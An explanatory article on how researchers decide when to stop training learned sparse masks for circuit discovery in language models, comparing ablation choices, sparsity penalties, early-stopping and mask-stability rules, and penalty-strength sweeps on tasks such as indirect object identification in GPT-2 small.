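# Stopping criteria for learned sparse masks in neural network interpretability

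## What a learned mask is and what it means to stop training one

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that analyses trained neural networks to find out which algorithms they carry out. Much of this work concerns circuits. A circuit is a subset of a network's components, or of the connections between them, that carries out one particular behaviour. One way to find a circuit is to train a mask, which is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, one per component, where 1 keeps the component and 0 removes it. The network's own weights stay frozen while gradient descent lowers the mask's numbers wherever it can without changing the network's output much. The stopping criterion is the rule for when to end this training, and the published circuit depends on it.

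The usual test case is a small grammatical task called indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a competent language model continues with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced how GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, solves this task. The model finds the names in the sentence, drops the one that occurs twice, and outputs the one that remains. These steps are carried out by attention heads, which move information from one word position to another. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, in 12 layers of 12, and the paper identified a circuit of 26. Some of these detect the repeated name, others steer attention away from it, and "name movers" copy the remaining name to the output.

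*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) lists practical reasons why IOI has stayed in use: the answer is a single token, which makes scoring easy; the templates vary in controlled ways; and there are earlier circuits to compare with. Reported figures for how well GPT-2 small does on the task differ. That paper puts its accuracy at about 80%, whereas Wang and colleagues found that it ranks Mary above John 99.3% of the time. This is presumably because ranking two names is easier than putting the right one ahead of every other word in the vocabulary. Faithfulness, meaning how closely a circuit alone reproduces the full model's behaviour, also depends on which of these measures is used.

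Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output by hand, one group of heads at a time. Trying every subset of heads is infeasible, since even 144 heads have about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets. Training a mask is a faster way to search them.

### What replaces a removed component

Removing a component from a network means replacing its output with another value, and the choice of value determines the kind of ablation. Zero ablation sets the output to 0. Wang and colleagues found that this gave noisy results, perhaps because later layers rely on a component's average output as a constant offset. They used mean ablation instead, averaging the component's output over sentences from the same template but with three unrelated names. This removes the information about who is who but keeps the grammar.

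The other common choice takes the component's value from one specific different prompt, typically a corrupted twin of the original in which the right answer changes. This fits well with masks that take intermediate values. Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, write the activation of a component with mask value m as

$$\tilde{A} = m\,A_{\text{clean}} + (1-m)\,A_{\text{corrupt}}$$

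so that m slides the component from its normal value to its corrupted one.

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, prefer the mean, with good reason. In one of their coding tasks, the two prompts of a pair share a variable name. Swapping activations within the pair leaves that name intact, so the part of the network that copies the name looks dispensable even though the task needs it. Their early circuits made with such swaps scored well, but they found the circuits unsatisfying.

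The same mask on the same network gives different output errors under different ablations, so a stopping rule such as "no more than 0.1 of error" has no fixed meaning unless the ablation is specified.

### The loss

Most recent methods minimise some version of

$$J = \mathrm{KL}(\text{full model} \,\|\, \text{masked model}) + \lambda \times \text{mask size}$$

The first term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the masked model's output distribution q is from the full model's distribution p. For one prompt it is the sum over possible next tokens y of p(y) ln(p(y)/q(y)), in units called nats, and training averages it over prompts. It is zero when the two distributions are identical. If the full model gives Mary 90% and John 10%, a masked model that gives them 80% and 20% has a divergence of 0.04 nats, and one that gives them 70% and 30% has 0.12. Because the formula weights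 each token by the full model's probability, it penalizes a masked model most heavily for giving little probability to a token to which the full model gives high probability.

The second term is the sparsity penalty. Without it, there is nothing to learn, because a mask of all ones reproduces the full model perfectly, as Shao and colleagues note. The penalty strength, λ (lambda), sets how much faithfulness can be lost for each component removed.

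*Beyond Components* (Ahmad, Joshi and Modi, 2025) trains masks on GPT-2 small with exactly this loss, and *SafeSeek* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses it to look for the parts of larger models that control refusals and implanted backdoors. Shao and colleagues instead use it to train a map that turns a small model's circuit into a mask for a bigger one.

These papers don't all define λ the same way, though, so a value from one has to be converted before it can be used in another. Yu and colleagues add up the mask values, so their λ is the penalty for each component. Shao and colleagues average them, so their λ is the penalty for keeping the entire model. With 700 components, a λ of 0.7 on the average equals 0.001 on the sum. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) multiplies the penalty by λ and everything else by 1 − λ, which makes the penalty's effective weight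 λ/(1 − λ). It also adds a term that directly rewards the right answer.

### How to charge for size

"Mask size" can mean the total of the mask values or the number of values that are not zero.

The L1 penalty is the total of the mask values. It is simple and differentiable, and it pushes every mask value down with the same force λ. However, it does not distinguish removing components from turning them down. Fifty components at full strength incur the same penalty as a hundred at half strength, and a head at half strength is not clearly in the circuit or out of it. *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (2026), which concerns masks over images, notes that an optimiser can lower an L1 penalty by "simply dimming the mask".

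The L0 penalty counts the components whose mask values are not zero. It penalizes a component at 0.2 as much as one at 1, so it does not push the values of the remaining components down. But the count changes in jumps, so it provides no useful gradient for training. Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through $L_0$ Regularization*, solved this problem with random gates, which they trained together with the weights to prune ordinary networks. *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks* (2021) applied the same gates to a pretrained model while keeping its weights fixed, and circuit research adopted this version.

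The gate follows what Louizos and colleagues call a hard-concrete distribution. Each component has one trainable number, log α. At every training step the method draws a random u between 0 and 1 and computes

$$s = \mathrm{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{\ln u - \ln(1-u) + \log\alpha}{\beta}\right)$$

which lies strictly between 0 and 1 and, for small β, mostly near one end. It then stretches s to the interval from −0.1 to 1.1 and clips whatever sticks out. The clipping is the trick. Everything that fell below 0 becomes exactly 0 and everything above 1 becomes exactly 1, so the component really is off in some draws and really is on in others, while the middle stays smooth enough for gradients. The penalty charges for the probability that the gate is not zero, and this has a closed form:

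$$P(\text{gate} \neq 0) = \mathrm{sigmoid}\!\left(\log\alpha - \beta \ln\tfrac{0.1}{1.1}\right)$$

After training, Louizos and colleagues drop the noise and use the clipped value of 1.2 × sigmoid(log α) − 0.1, which can be fractional. With β = 2/3, the setting in *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization* (2024), a gate with log α = 0 is at least partly open in 83% of training draws and has a noise-free value of one half. The noise-free value reaches 0 only when log α falls to about −2.4, where the gate is still open in 31% of training draws. Hard-concrete gates produce fewer fractional values than an L1 penalty does, but they still produce some, and the final network differs from the noisy one used in training.

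A straight-through mask runs the network with only 0s and 1s. In the version of Yu and colleagues, each component has a soft value m, and its mask is 1 if m exceeds 0.5 and 0 otherwise. A threshold has a slope of zero nearly everywhere, so the true gradient would almost never change m. The backward pass therefore treats the threshold as the identity and passes the gradient straight to m. Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013) introduced this method in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* and acknowledged that it is a heuristic. *Masking as an Efficient Alternative to Finetuning for Pretrained Language Models* (2020) had already used it to train thresholded masks on frozen language models. Gao and colleagues use a similar method, with a step function in the forward pass and the slope of a sigmoid in the backward pass.

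Louizos and colleagues rejected the straight-through approach because its gradients are biased, but the error may be tolerable. *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (2020) points out that with masks on weights, each gradient path crosses at most one such approximation, so the errors do not accumulate with depth. In exchange for the bias, the KL is computed on an actual circuit of zeros and ones during training. The L1 and L0 penalties are also equal on such a mask, because the sum of its entries is the number of ones.

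### Halting, aiming and rounding

Papers use "stopping" loosely for three separate decisions.

**Halting** is the decision to end the optimiser's run, either after a fixed number of steps or when some quantity has stopped changing. This is the literal meaning of "stopping" and, in a well-behaved run, possibly the least important of the three. A loss curve can flatten for reasons unrelated to the circuit. Gao and colleagues, for instance, shrink the learning rate steadily over the run, which makes every curve level off at the end because the optimiser is taking ever smaller steps. With straight-through masks, a component's soft value can also drift towards the threshold for a long time while the circuit, and therefore J, stays exactly the same, so a component may still be about to be removed when the curve is flat.

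**Aiming** is deciding how much faithfulness to trade for sparsity, which is the share of components that the mask removes. Smaller circuits tend to be less faithful, and the best available compromises form a trade-off curve, also called a Pareto frontier. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) defines a circuit made of connections as lying on this curve when no alternative has both a smaller share of the connections and a lower KL. Further training cannot determine which point on the curve to choose. *IBCircuit* (2026) found that, at an equal number of training steps, a larger weight on its size term gave circuits with a larger KL. It advises setting the weight according to whether the user prefers a sparser circuit or a more faithful one.

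A researcher can set the target for training by choosing the penalty strength λ, a size, or a tolerable loss. Yu and colleagues define a circuit by a size limit (minimise the KL while keeping at most a given share of the model) but train with a penalty instead. The two are not interchangeable in practice, because the λ that leads to a given size is unknown beforehand. *Position* (2025), which argues for constraints in place of fixed penalties, describes a search for the λ that would bring a small image classifier with hard-concrete gates to 50% density. The search covered penalty strengths between 0.001 and 1, repeatedly halving the range on a log scale, and stopped once the density was within one percentage point of 50%. *Controlled Sparsity via Constrained Optimization* (2022) makes the density itself the setting, which is easier to interpret and removes the repeated tuning. Both papers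 are about compressing networks rather than explaining them. A 50% target is reasonable for compression but may not be for a circuit, because nobody knows a circuit's proper size in advance.

**Rounding**, or discretisation, turns a soft mask into a list of components, usually by applying a threshold and sometimes by choosing a new size. Yu and colleagues use a straight-through estimator because they object to any rounding after training, which would mean testing a different network from the one that was trained. *S^3martCirc* (2026) keeps its mask soft but adds v(1 − v) to the loss for each mask value v, a term that is largest at one half and vanishes at 0 and 1. This leaves less to round, but it also creates pressure, unrelated to the task, to commit to components early, which seems a real drawback if the commitment is wrong. A rounding decision can remain even when the mask is binary during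 training. Gao and colleagues choose the circuit's size again after training, and the new size is sometimes far from the one the optimiser reached.

### One run, several circuits

An invented example shows how far the answers can spread. A model has 1,000 components, λ is 0.001 per component, and the mask contains only zeros and ones. Training starts from the full model and passes through these checkpoints:

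| Step | Components kept | KL (nats) | J | KL added per component removed since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 1.000 | – |
| 500 | 400 | 0.02 | 0.420 | 0.00003 |
| 1,000 | 150 | 0.06 | 0.210 | 0.00016 |
| 1,500 | 80 | 0.10 | 0.180 | 0.00057 |
| 2,000 | 50 | 0.125 | 0.175 | 0.00083 |
| 3,000 | 30 | 0.145 | 0.175 | 0.00100 |

The last column shows why J levels off while the circuit is still shrinking. Removing a component lowers the penalty by λ but adds to the KL, so J falls as long as the added KL is below 0.001. Removing the first 600 components adds almost nothing. Later removals add steadily more, and between steps 2,000 and 3,000 the optimiser removes 20 components that add an average of 0.02/20 = 0.001 each, which is exactly λ. J therefore stays at 0.175 while the circuit loses 40% of its components, and the run would look converged to someone watching only the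 loss.

λ is most usefully read as the largest loss of faithfulness the researcher will accept to remove one more component. It corresponds to the point on the trade-off curve where the next removal would reduce faithfulness by λ. If the curve bends sharply there, the choice of circuit is well determined. If the curve runs straight for a while at a slope close to λ, as it does in the last two rows, quite different circuits have nearly the same J, and optimising for longer does not determine which to choose.

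Changing λ moves the choice a long way. Scoring the same six checkpoints with λ = 0.0005 makes the mask with 150 components the best of them, at 0.135. With λ = 0.002 it is the one with 30, at 0.205. (A real run at another λ would also take another path, so this probably understates the effect.)

Statistics offers some values for λ that are not arbitrary, but their justification does not carry over well to learned masks. Louizos and colleagues point out that the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria, two textbook rules for choosing between statistical models, correspond to particular penalty strengths. For a loss averaged over N examples, these are 1/N and (ln N)/(2N), or 0.001 and about 0.0035 for 1,000 prompts. In both criteria, N is the number of independent observations of the world. A researcher studying a mask can have the full model label as many prompts as the budget allows, and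 so chooses N and therefore λ.

The KL column starts at zero and rises from the first removal onwards. The standard machine learning rule of stopping when the error on held-out data stops falling would therefore return the full model at step 0 if applied to the KL alone. Starting from the full model is common. Yu and colleagues initialise every mask value near 1, and the hard-concrete experiments in *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization* begin with practically every gate open. By contrast, a mask that starts at one half everywhere damages the network from the outset, and its KL can fall for a while as the important components recover. Whether it is meaningful to report that "the loss has stabilised" therefore depends on where the mask began and whether the loss includes the penalty.

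The criteria that do work on this run disagree:

- A limit of 0.10 on the KL picks the mask at step 1,500, with **80** components.
- A sparsity target of 95% picks the mask at step 2,000, with **50**.
- A plateau in J picks **50** if the rule gives up as soon as J stops falling, and **30** if it waits another 1,000 steps and reports the mask it then has.

The optimiser, the prompts and λ are the same for all three circuits. None of the circuits is a mistake, and each is on the trade-off curve as far as this run reveals it. However, every stopping rule uses only size and output, so all three circuits could be missing a redundant second copy of the mechanism without any rule detecting it.

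Rounding a soft mask can change the circuit's size as much as changing the patience did. Suppose the mask at step 2,000 had been soft, and its size of 50 consisted of 40 components at full strength and 20 at half strength. A threshold of 0.4 would then give a circuit of 60 components, and a threshold of 0.6 would give one of 40. The KL of either circuit may differ from the 0.125 in the table, because the optimiser never ran either of them.

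## Halting when the held-out loss stops improving: masks over singular directions in GPT-2 small

Early stopping is the most familiar way to end training in machine learning. The researcher checks the loss on held-out data at intervals and halts once it has failed to improve for a set number of checks, known as the patience. This guards against overfitting, since a mask can adapt to quirks of its training prompts, after which its loss on new prompts levels off or rises. Ahmad and colleagues use this rule in GPT-2 small for masks over singular directions, which are much smaller units than attention heads.

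### Splitting a matrix into directions

Singular value decomposition breaks any matrix W into a sum of simple pieces:

$$W = \sum_k \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^{\top}$$

Piece k measures how far the input points along one direction, u_k, multiplies the result by a strength σ_k (the singular value), and produces output along another direction, v_k. The u's are at right angles to one another, as are the v's. Ahmad and colleagues call the pieces singular directions and give each its own mask value because one head may do several jobs. In head 9.6, one of the name movers, they found a direction that responds to names, another that separates people from actions, and a third that responds to the first word of the prompt.

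The method decomposes four kinds of matrix, with each bias folded into its matrix. Each attention head has a query-key matrix, which determines which words it attends to, and an output-value matrix, which determines what it copies from them. Each of the 12 MLP layers, which process every word position separately, has an input matrix and an output matrix. A query-key matrix has 64 directions of non-zero strength, and an output-value matrix has 65. If the MLP matrices have full rank, the whole model has about 37,000 directions to mask.

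For the output-value and MLP matrices, a mask value blends a direction's normal input with its input from a corrupted prompt, much as Shao and colleagues do with whole components. For the query-key matrices, a mask value of 0 instead deletes the direction. Ahmad and colleagues avoid blending there because it would mix comparisons between normal words with comparisons to corrupted ones. If the two kinds of comparison gave similar scores, training would switch off a direction that the task needs. The KL therefore reflects zero ablation for the attention pattern and corrupted values for everything else.

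Because of blending, the mask keeps directions whose activity differs between the original and corrupted prompts, however strong or weak those directions are. One direction in layer 11 pushes the output towards "her" and "herself" with a strength of 22.07, the largest among the gender-related directions the paper lists, but its mask value is 0.000013. It is about equally active on prompts that call for "he" (0.755 on average) and "she" (0.774), so replacing its input with the corrupted one changes almost nothing. A weaker direction in layer 10, with a strength of 9.15, averages −0.27 on "he" prompts and +0.65 on "she" prompts, and has a mask value of 1.00.

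### The rule and what it leaves open

The loss is the KL divergence plus an L1 penalty, weighted by λ = 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ for all three tasks in the paper. λ sets the trade-off between low KL divergence and a sparse mask, and the paper reports results for only this value. The paper's only description of its stopping rule is that optimisation ends early "once the held-out reconstruction loss stabilizes".

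It is unclear whether that loss includes the penalty. A table caption says KL measures "reconstruction loss", which suggests it does not. The appendix is less specific, using "validation loss" in one place and "validation performance" in another.

The penalty is about 5.6 nats with all 37,000 directions fully on, and still up to about 0.5 nats at the end of training on IOI, when the KL is 0.21. A curve of the KL plus the penalty would therefore mostly track the size of the mask, and would fall for as long as training kept removing directions without raising the KL much.

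How the KL alone changes during training depends on the mask's starting values, which the published algorithm restricts only to between 0 and 1. If they are all near 1, the KL only rises, and "stabilises" would have to mean "stops rising". If they start at one half, a standard early stopping routine might halt at the KL's lowest point, before the penalty has finished removing directions. The circuit's size would then depend on when training stopped as well as on λ.

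The paper also doesn't specify a patience value, a threshold for how small a change counts as stable, or whether the reported mask is the last or the best one.

The length of training is uncertain. The hyperparameter table gives 15 epochs (passes through the training prompts), while the text beside it gives a maximum of 150. Both could be correct if the runs for all three tasks stopped at epoch 15. One of the numbers may also be a typo.

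The published mask values favour the 150 epochs given in the text over 15, if each value is the sigmoid of a freely trained number. That is a guess, but it would explain values such as 0.000013, which are very small without being zero. To produce that value, the trained number would have to be about −11.2. The optimiser, AdamW, moves each number by at most roughly the learning rate per step, here 0.01, so reaching −11.2 from zero would take about 1,100 steps. The gender pronoun task has 1,000 training prompts in batches of 64, or 16 steps per epoch, so 1,100 steps would take about 70 epochs, while 15 epochs would provide only 240 steps. The actual settings may be in the code that Ahmad and colleagues released.

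### Similar KL, different answers

Besides IOI, the paper tests a greater-than task and a gender pronoun task. In the greater-than task, the model should continue "The treaty lasted from the year 1314 to the year 13" with a number above 14. In the gender pronoun task, it should continue "So David is a really great friend, isn't" with "he".

| | IOI | Greater-than | Gender pronoun |
|---|---|---|---|
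| Training prompts | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Validation prompts | 200 | 500 | 155 |
| Relative sparsity | 91.32% | 95.21% | 96.81% |
| Active directions (calculated) | about 3,200 | about 1,800 | about 1,200 |
| KL (nats) | 0.21 ± 0.02 | 0.23 ± 0.03 | 0.13 ± 0.01 |
| Exact match | 0.77 ± 0.06 | 0.33 ± 0.06 | 0.86 ± 0.07 |
| Accuracy, masked / full model | 0.70 / 0.79 | not given | 0.75 / 0.77 |

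Relative sparsity is the share of the roughly 37,000 trainable directions that the mask removes. Ahmad and colleagues also report a "full" sparsity of 98.66% for IOI, but this includes several hundred directions per attention matrix whose strength was practically zero before training, so relative sparsity is more informative. Neither figure can be compared directly with the 26 of 144 heads that Wang and colleagues found by hand, because a head can be active in only a few of its directions.

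The small size of the validation sets matters less for detecting a plateau than it would for the final scores. Every check uses the same 200 prompts, so an unusually hard sample raises the whole loss curve without changing its shape much. The final scores come from separate test sets of 1,000, 2,000 and 307 prompts.

A more serious problem is that a curve can flatten at any height, and the stopping rule sets no limit on the KL. A KL of 0.21 would result if the full model gave "Mary" a probability of 90% and the masked model gave it about 61%. The learned masks have a lower KL than the simpler methods of selecting the strongest directions or random ones. This supports the choice of directions, but it doesn't make 0.21 small.

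The IOI and greater-than masks have nearly the same KL but very different exact match scores. Exact match appears to be the share of prompts on which the masked model and the full model have the same top token. If so, masking changes the top token on 23% of IOI prompts and 67% of greater-than prompts. A stopping rule based only on KL would rate the two masks as about equally good.

The changes in top token on greater-than may all be swaps between correct answers. After "from the year 1314 to the year 13", any ending from 15 to 99 is correct, so the full model may spread its probability over many nearly tied candidates. Suppose it gives its top token 5.1% and the runner-up 4.9%. A masked model that swaps these two probabilities has a different top token but a KL of only 0.00008 nats. On IOI, if the full model gives Mary 90% and John 10%, a masked model that ranks John above Mary has a KL of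 at least 0.37 nats. Many more top tokens can therefore change on greater-than than on IOI for the same KL.

This probably accounts for much of the gap, but the paper doesn't show how close the full model's leading candidates are, and it gives no accuracy for this task. A KL of 0.23 could also reflect real damage. If the full model puts 95% of its probability on valid years, a masked model with that KL could put as little as 68% there. Comparing the total probability each model puts on valid years would show whether the masked model harmlessly shifts probability among those years or loses the ability to compare numbers.

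Accuracy can also hide changes. On the gender pronoun task, it falls only from 0.77 to 0.75, but the top token changes on about 14% of prompts. Some of those changes must have corrected an error or replaced one wrong answer with another. A circuit is meant to explain what the full model does, including its mistakes, so these changes also count against the mask.

### What counts as an active direction

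The mask remains soft after training. To calculate sparsity, Ahmad and colleagues count a direction as active if its mask value is above 0.01. Many of the values they print are close to 0 or 1, but some are in between. The three directions in head 9.6 have values of 0.53, 0.64 and 0.97, and one direction in a greater-than head has a value of 0.15.

The low cut-off is conservative in that it counts a direction at 2% of its strength in full, whereas a cut-off of 0.5 would make the circuit look smaller. However, the paper uses the cut-off only for counting. The reported KL evidently belongs to the soft mask, and the paper gives no KL for a mask with every active direction fully on and every other one fully off. The sparsity and the KL in the table therefore describe slightly different masks.

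The cut-off also makes the held-out loss an indirect measure of whether the reported circuit size has settled, because that size depends on how many mask values have crossed the cut-off. Suppose the mask values of 1,000 directions fall from 0.02 to 0.005. The penalty drops by only about 0.002 nats, and the KL should hardly move, because these directions were contributing very little. A plateau rule could easily stop training before this happens. Yet the fall would raise the relative sparsity by 2.7 percentage points, and on the gender pronoun task 1,000 directions are nearly the whole circuit.

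### Halting when the mask stops changing

A more direct rule is to watch the mask. *Drawing early-bird tickets* (You, Li and colleagues, 2019) presents such a rule for pruning image classifiers. It builds on the lottery ticket hypothesis that a large network contains small subnetworks, or "winning tickets", that can reach comparable accuracy when trained alone. Finding a winning ticket normally requires training the large network to the end, which cancels much of the computation saved. The rule is meant to find one early.

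They fix the share of channels to remove in advance, for example 50%. A channel is one of the feature maps in a layer of an image network, and each has a trained scaling factor that serves as a measure of its importance. The procedure repeats four steps:

1. Train the whole network for one epoch.
2. Mark the channels with the smallest scaling factors as 0, up to the chosen share, and the rest as 1.
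3. Count the positions at which this mask differs from the previous epoch's (the Hamming distance), and normalise the count to lie between 0 and 1.
4. Halt if the last five distances are all below 0.1.

The window of five prevents a single epoch with little mask change early in training from ending the search. In runs of 160 epochs on a standard image dataset, the masks changed quickly at first, only mildly after about 10 epochs, and hardly at all after about 80. Subnetworks taken as early as epoch 20 trained to high accuracy, and some did better than those taken at the end. For one of the networks, the check added at most 0.07% to the energy used.

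Later papers apply the idea to other kinds of network. *Early Transformers* (2024) measures the distance between the masks of consecutive epochs in vision transformers, and in language models during fine-tuning. *Early-Bird Diffusion* (2025), which concerns image generators, lists earlier applications to convolutional networks, other generative models and graph networks. *When to Prune?* similarly prunes once the dominant subnetwork's structure stabilizes. The goal in all of these papers is to reduce the computation needed for training, and it is unclear whether anyone has used the rule to decide when a circuit is finished.

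The rule would need some changes first. Its threshold of 0.1 is loose and could be meaningless for a sparse circuit. If the distance is a share of all units, the gender pronoun mask, which keeps 3.19% of its directions, could replace every direction it keeps between two epochs and would still count as stable, with a distance of only 0.064. The invented run described earlier has the same problem, since the 20 components it lost on the plateau were 40% of the circuit but only 2% of the model. For learned masks, it makes more sense to divide the number of changes by the size of the circuit.

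You and colleagues could also tolerate a loose threshold because they train the subnetwork afterwards, which may compensate for a few badly chosen channels. A circuit's weights stay frozen, so they cannot adjust when a direction is wrongly removed. You and colleagues also prune a fixed share of channels, so only the choice of channels can change. Under an L1 penalty, the number of directions kept can also change, sometimes slowly. A circuit that loses 1% of its directions every epoch would pass most comparisons between consecutive epochs while shrinking by about 40% over 50 epochs. Comparing the current mask with one from ten or twenty epochs earlier would catch this.

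A zero-one mask also hides changes in mask values that have not yet crossed the cut-off. *LOFT* (2022), another pruning paper, compares rankings instead. It ranks the filters by the size of their weights at two points in training and adds up how many places each has moved, counting moves at some positions more heavily than at others. The same measure would work for soft mask values and could show that directions are still moving toward removal before any of them reaches 0.01. It would need some care near the ends of the scale, where thousands of directions have almost identical values and their order is mostly noise.

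A shrinking learning rate can make all of these measures unreliable, just as it can flatten a loss curve. A simple safeguard is to raise the learning rate again after the stopping rule is met, train for a few more epochs, and see whether the same directions remain.

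## Setting the penalty strength and training for a fixed number of steps: Subnetwork Probing and its successors

Researchers most often fix the number of training steps in advance, which is simpler than monitoring the loss curve or the mask. They train masks at several values of the penalty strength λ and keep the one they like best. Because every run has the same length, λ determines the size of the circuit, so choosing λ largely replaces choosing when to stop. Papers differ a lot in how clearly they explain why a given λ is the right one.

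### The original recipe

The practice goes back to *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, in which Steven Cao, Victor Sanh and Alexander Rush introduced Subnetwork Probing. They wanted to know what grammatical information BERT, a language model from 2018, had picked up in training. The usual test trains a small classifier on the model's activations, but a classifier with enough parameters can learn the task by itself, so its success is weak evidence about BERT. Cao and colleagues instead froze BERT's weights and trained a mask over them with hard-concrete gates, together with an output layer that turns BERT's activations into labels. Their loss is

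$$\text{task loss} + \lambda \times \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} P(\text{gate}_i \neq 0)$$

where d is the number of gates. The task loss compares the masked model's predictions with the correct labels. A KL term would compare them with the full model's output, so this older loss rewards a mask for doing the task well even if BERT itself does it differently. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) still uses the same loss, and turns the mask into zeros and ones with a threshold afterwards.

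Training lasts 30 epochs. λ stays at 0 for the first quarter, rises linearly to its maximum over the next half, and stays there for the last quarter. Cao and colleagues say this schedule improves the search. It also ties the penalty to the length of the run. Stopping at epoch 15 would produce a mask trained with at most half the intended λ, and a plateau rule could end the run in the first seven epochs, before any penalty was applied.

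Cao and colleagues set the maximum λ to 1 for their main accuracy comparisons. To find which layers each task depends on, they wanted to remove as many weights as possible, so they used the largest of 1, 5, 25 and 125 that kept accuracy within 10% of fine-tuning, which trains all of BERT's weights on the task. The tasks were labelling parts of speech, identifying which words in a sentence depend on which, and finding names of people, places and organisations.

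| Maximum λ | Parts of speech | Dependencies | Names |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.39 | 86.86 | 87.94 |
| 5 | 92.41 | 85.99 | 84.48 |
| 25 | 90.66 | 83.12 | 72.26 |
| 125 | 84.86 | 74.49 | 50.67 |
| Fine-tuning | 95.69 | 89.93 | 93.68 |
| Lowest acceptable score (calculated) | 86.1 | 80.9 | 84.3 |

By these scores, the rule selects a λ of 25 for the first two tasks and 5 for names. Compared with a λ of 1, a λ of 25 lowers the score by under three points on parts of speech but by almost sixteen on names. The choice for names was also close, since 84.48 is less than 0.2 points above the threshold and a slightly worse run would have led to a λ of 1.

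The real stopping criterion here is the 10% tolerance, and Cao and colleagues adjusted λ to meet it. They varied λ only coarsely, so for parts of speech the largest acceptable value could lie anywhere between 25 and 125.

Cao and colleagues also ran a control that deserves wider use, training masks on a copy of BERT with its encoder weights reset to random values, which should encode much less about grammar. At a λ of 125, the random copy scored higher than the real BERT on parts of speech (86.10 against 84.86) and on names (57.56 against 50.67). Masks that score higher on a random network can't show what BERT learned, and they concluded that this λ seems to make the masks too sparse. The comparison gives an upper limit on λ without anyone having to pick a tolerance.

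### A sweep judged by two tests

Davies, Nadeau and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Variable Binding Circuitry with Desiderata*, chose λ by testing what the selected components do. They studied how LLaMA-13B, a language model with 13 billion parameters, looks up the value of a variable when it solves short arithmetic problems. Their mask covers 1,640 attention heads and MLP layers, and it selects components to replace rather than components to keep. The right set of components should pass two tests:

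- **Value dependence:** if the selected components take their activations from a prompt in which x has another value, the model should give that other prompt's answer.
- **Operation invariance:** if they take their activations from a prompt that subtracts instead of adds (or the reverse), the answer should stay the same, because looking up x doesn't depend on what happens to it next.

The penalty, called ℓ0.5, is the sum of the square roots of the mask values. It is about 71 for a hundred components with mask values of 0.5 and 50 for fifty components with values of 1. An L1 penalty would be 50 in both cases, so ℓ0.5 does more to discourage half-selected components. Davies and colleagues rounded the mask after training and found that this usually made little difference, which they attributed to the penalty.

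They trained a separate mask for each of several values of λ and scored all of them on held-out problems. About 10 components was the smallest number that did well on both tests. With fewer, value dependence was low, presumably because some of the heads that copy the value were missing. They used λ = 0.03, which selected nine heads and one MLP layer. Replacing these ten switched the model to the other prompt's answer 84% of the time, compared with 18% for the untouched model. When only the operation changed, replacing them left the answer unchanged 82% of the time. The scores were as good or better on multiplication, which was not in the training problems.

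This is a more convincing way to set λ than a tolerance on one score, but the held-out set contains only 90 problems. An accuracy of 84% therefore has a standard error of at least 4 percentage points, and the sweep can't reliably distinguish a circuit of 10 components from one of 9 or 12. Davies and colleagues also seem to have used the same held-out problems to choose λ and to report their results, though that probably matters little for a jump from 18% to 84%.

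When Davies and colleagues dropped the second test from the training loss, the mask again selected 10 components and scored even higher on value dependence, at 93%. But it left the answer unchanged only 11% of the time when the operation changed. All ten components were MLP layers, mostly late in the model, and only one of them was in the other circuit. They suggest that these layers write out the final answer, which would explain why replacing them changes the output in every case. A sweep of λ judged on value dependence alone could have selected this wrong circuit, which is exactly the same size as the other one.

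### Replacing the count with mutual information

*IBCircuit*, by Bian, Niu and colleagues, changes what the penalty measures. It mixes each head's activation h with random noise,

$$\hat{h} = m\,h + (1-m)\,\varepsilon$$

where the noise ε has the same mean and variance as the head's activations across the batch. This does away with corrupted prompts. In place of a count, the penalty is an upper bound on the mutual information between the noisy activations and the original ones, meaning how much the noisy version reveals about the original. A weight α plays the part of λ.

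The paper's appendix derives this penalty for a single head. Averaged over the head's activations, it simplifies to

$$-\ln(1-m) - m + m^2$$

which is 0.015 at a mask value of 0.1, 0.44 at 0.5 and 2.2 at 0.9, and grows without limit as m approaches 1. So there is almost no pressure on a head that is nearly off to go all the way to zero, and no head can ever be fully on. (The formula in the paper's main text doesn't follow from this derivation. It takes the logarithm of a sum instead of adding up logarithms, and the sum is negative as defined, so only the code can settle which penalty the experiments used.)

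A mask trained this way stays soft, so producing a list of heads requires a cutoff. Bian and colleagues keep the k heads with the highest mask values, for a k the researcher chooses. For heads, they always use α = 1 and 1,300 epochs, so k determines the size of the circuit and the rounding step serves as the stopping criterion. For connections, they train for 3,000 epochs with α between 0.01 and 1, using a higher α to get fewer connections.

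On IOI, raising α gave a lower average mask value after the same number of training steps, and the higher KL already described. A larger α may lead to a different final mask, or part of the difference may arise because it reaches low mask values sooner. Comparing runs at equal steps doesn't separate these explanations. The paper's advice to set α by the user's preference is reasonable for drawing a trade-off curve but doesn't help anyone who needs to report one circuit.

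Bian and colleagues also compared their mutual-information penalty with the one from Subnetwork Probing by using each in their own method on the greater-than task. With the Subnetwork Probing penalty, the method did about as well with fewer than 20 heads and clearly worse at every larger size, both on KL divergence and on the probability given to correct years. They conclude that the mutual-information penalty better preserves what the model can do.

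The way the paper cuts its masks may account for part of the difference. A count penalty pushes the mask values of unneeded heads towards zero, so their ranking means little. If training had settled on about 20 heads, keeping the top 60 would add 40 more almost arbitrarily. The mutual-information penalty, by contrast, leaves a graded ranking. The paper also gives no separate penalty strength for the swapped version, so the two penalties may not have been equally well tuned.

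### One λ for blocks, heads and neurons

*Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*, by Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, trains masks on whole attention and MLP blocks, attention heads, and individual neurons at the same time. For GPT-2 small, this takes 55,465 mask parameters. The loss weights the L0 penalties by λ, and the KL and a margin loss by 1 − λ.

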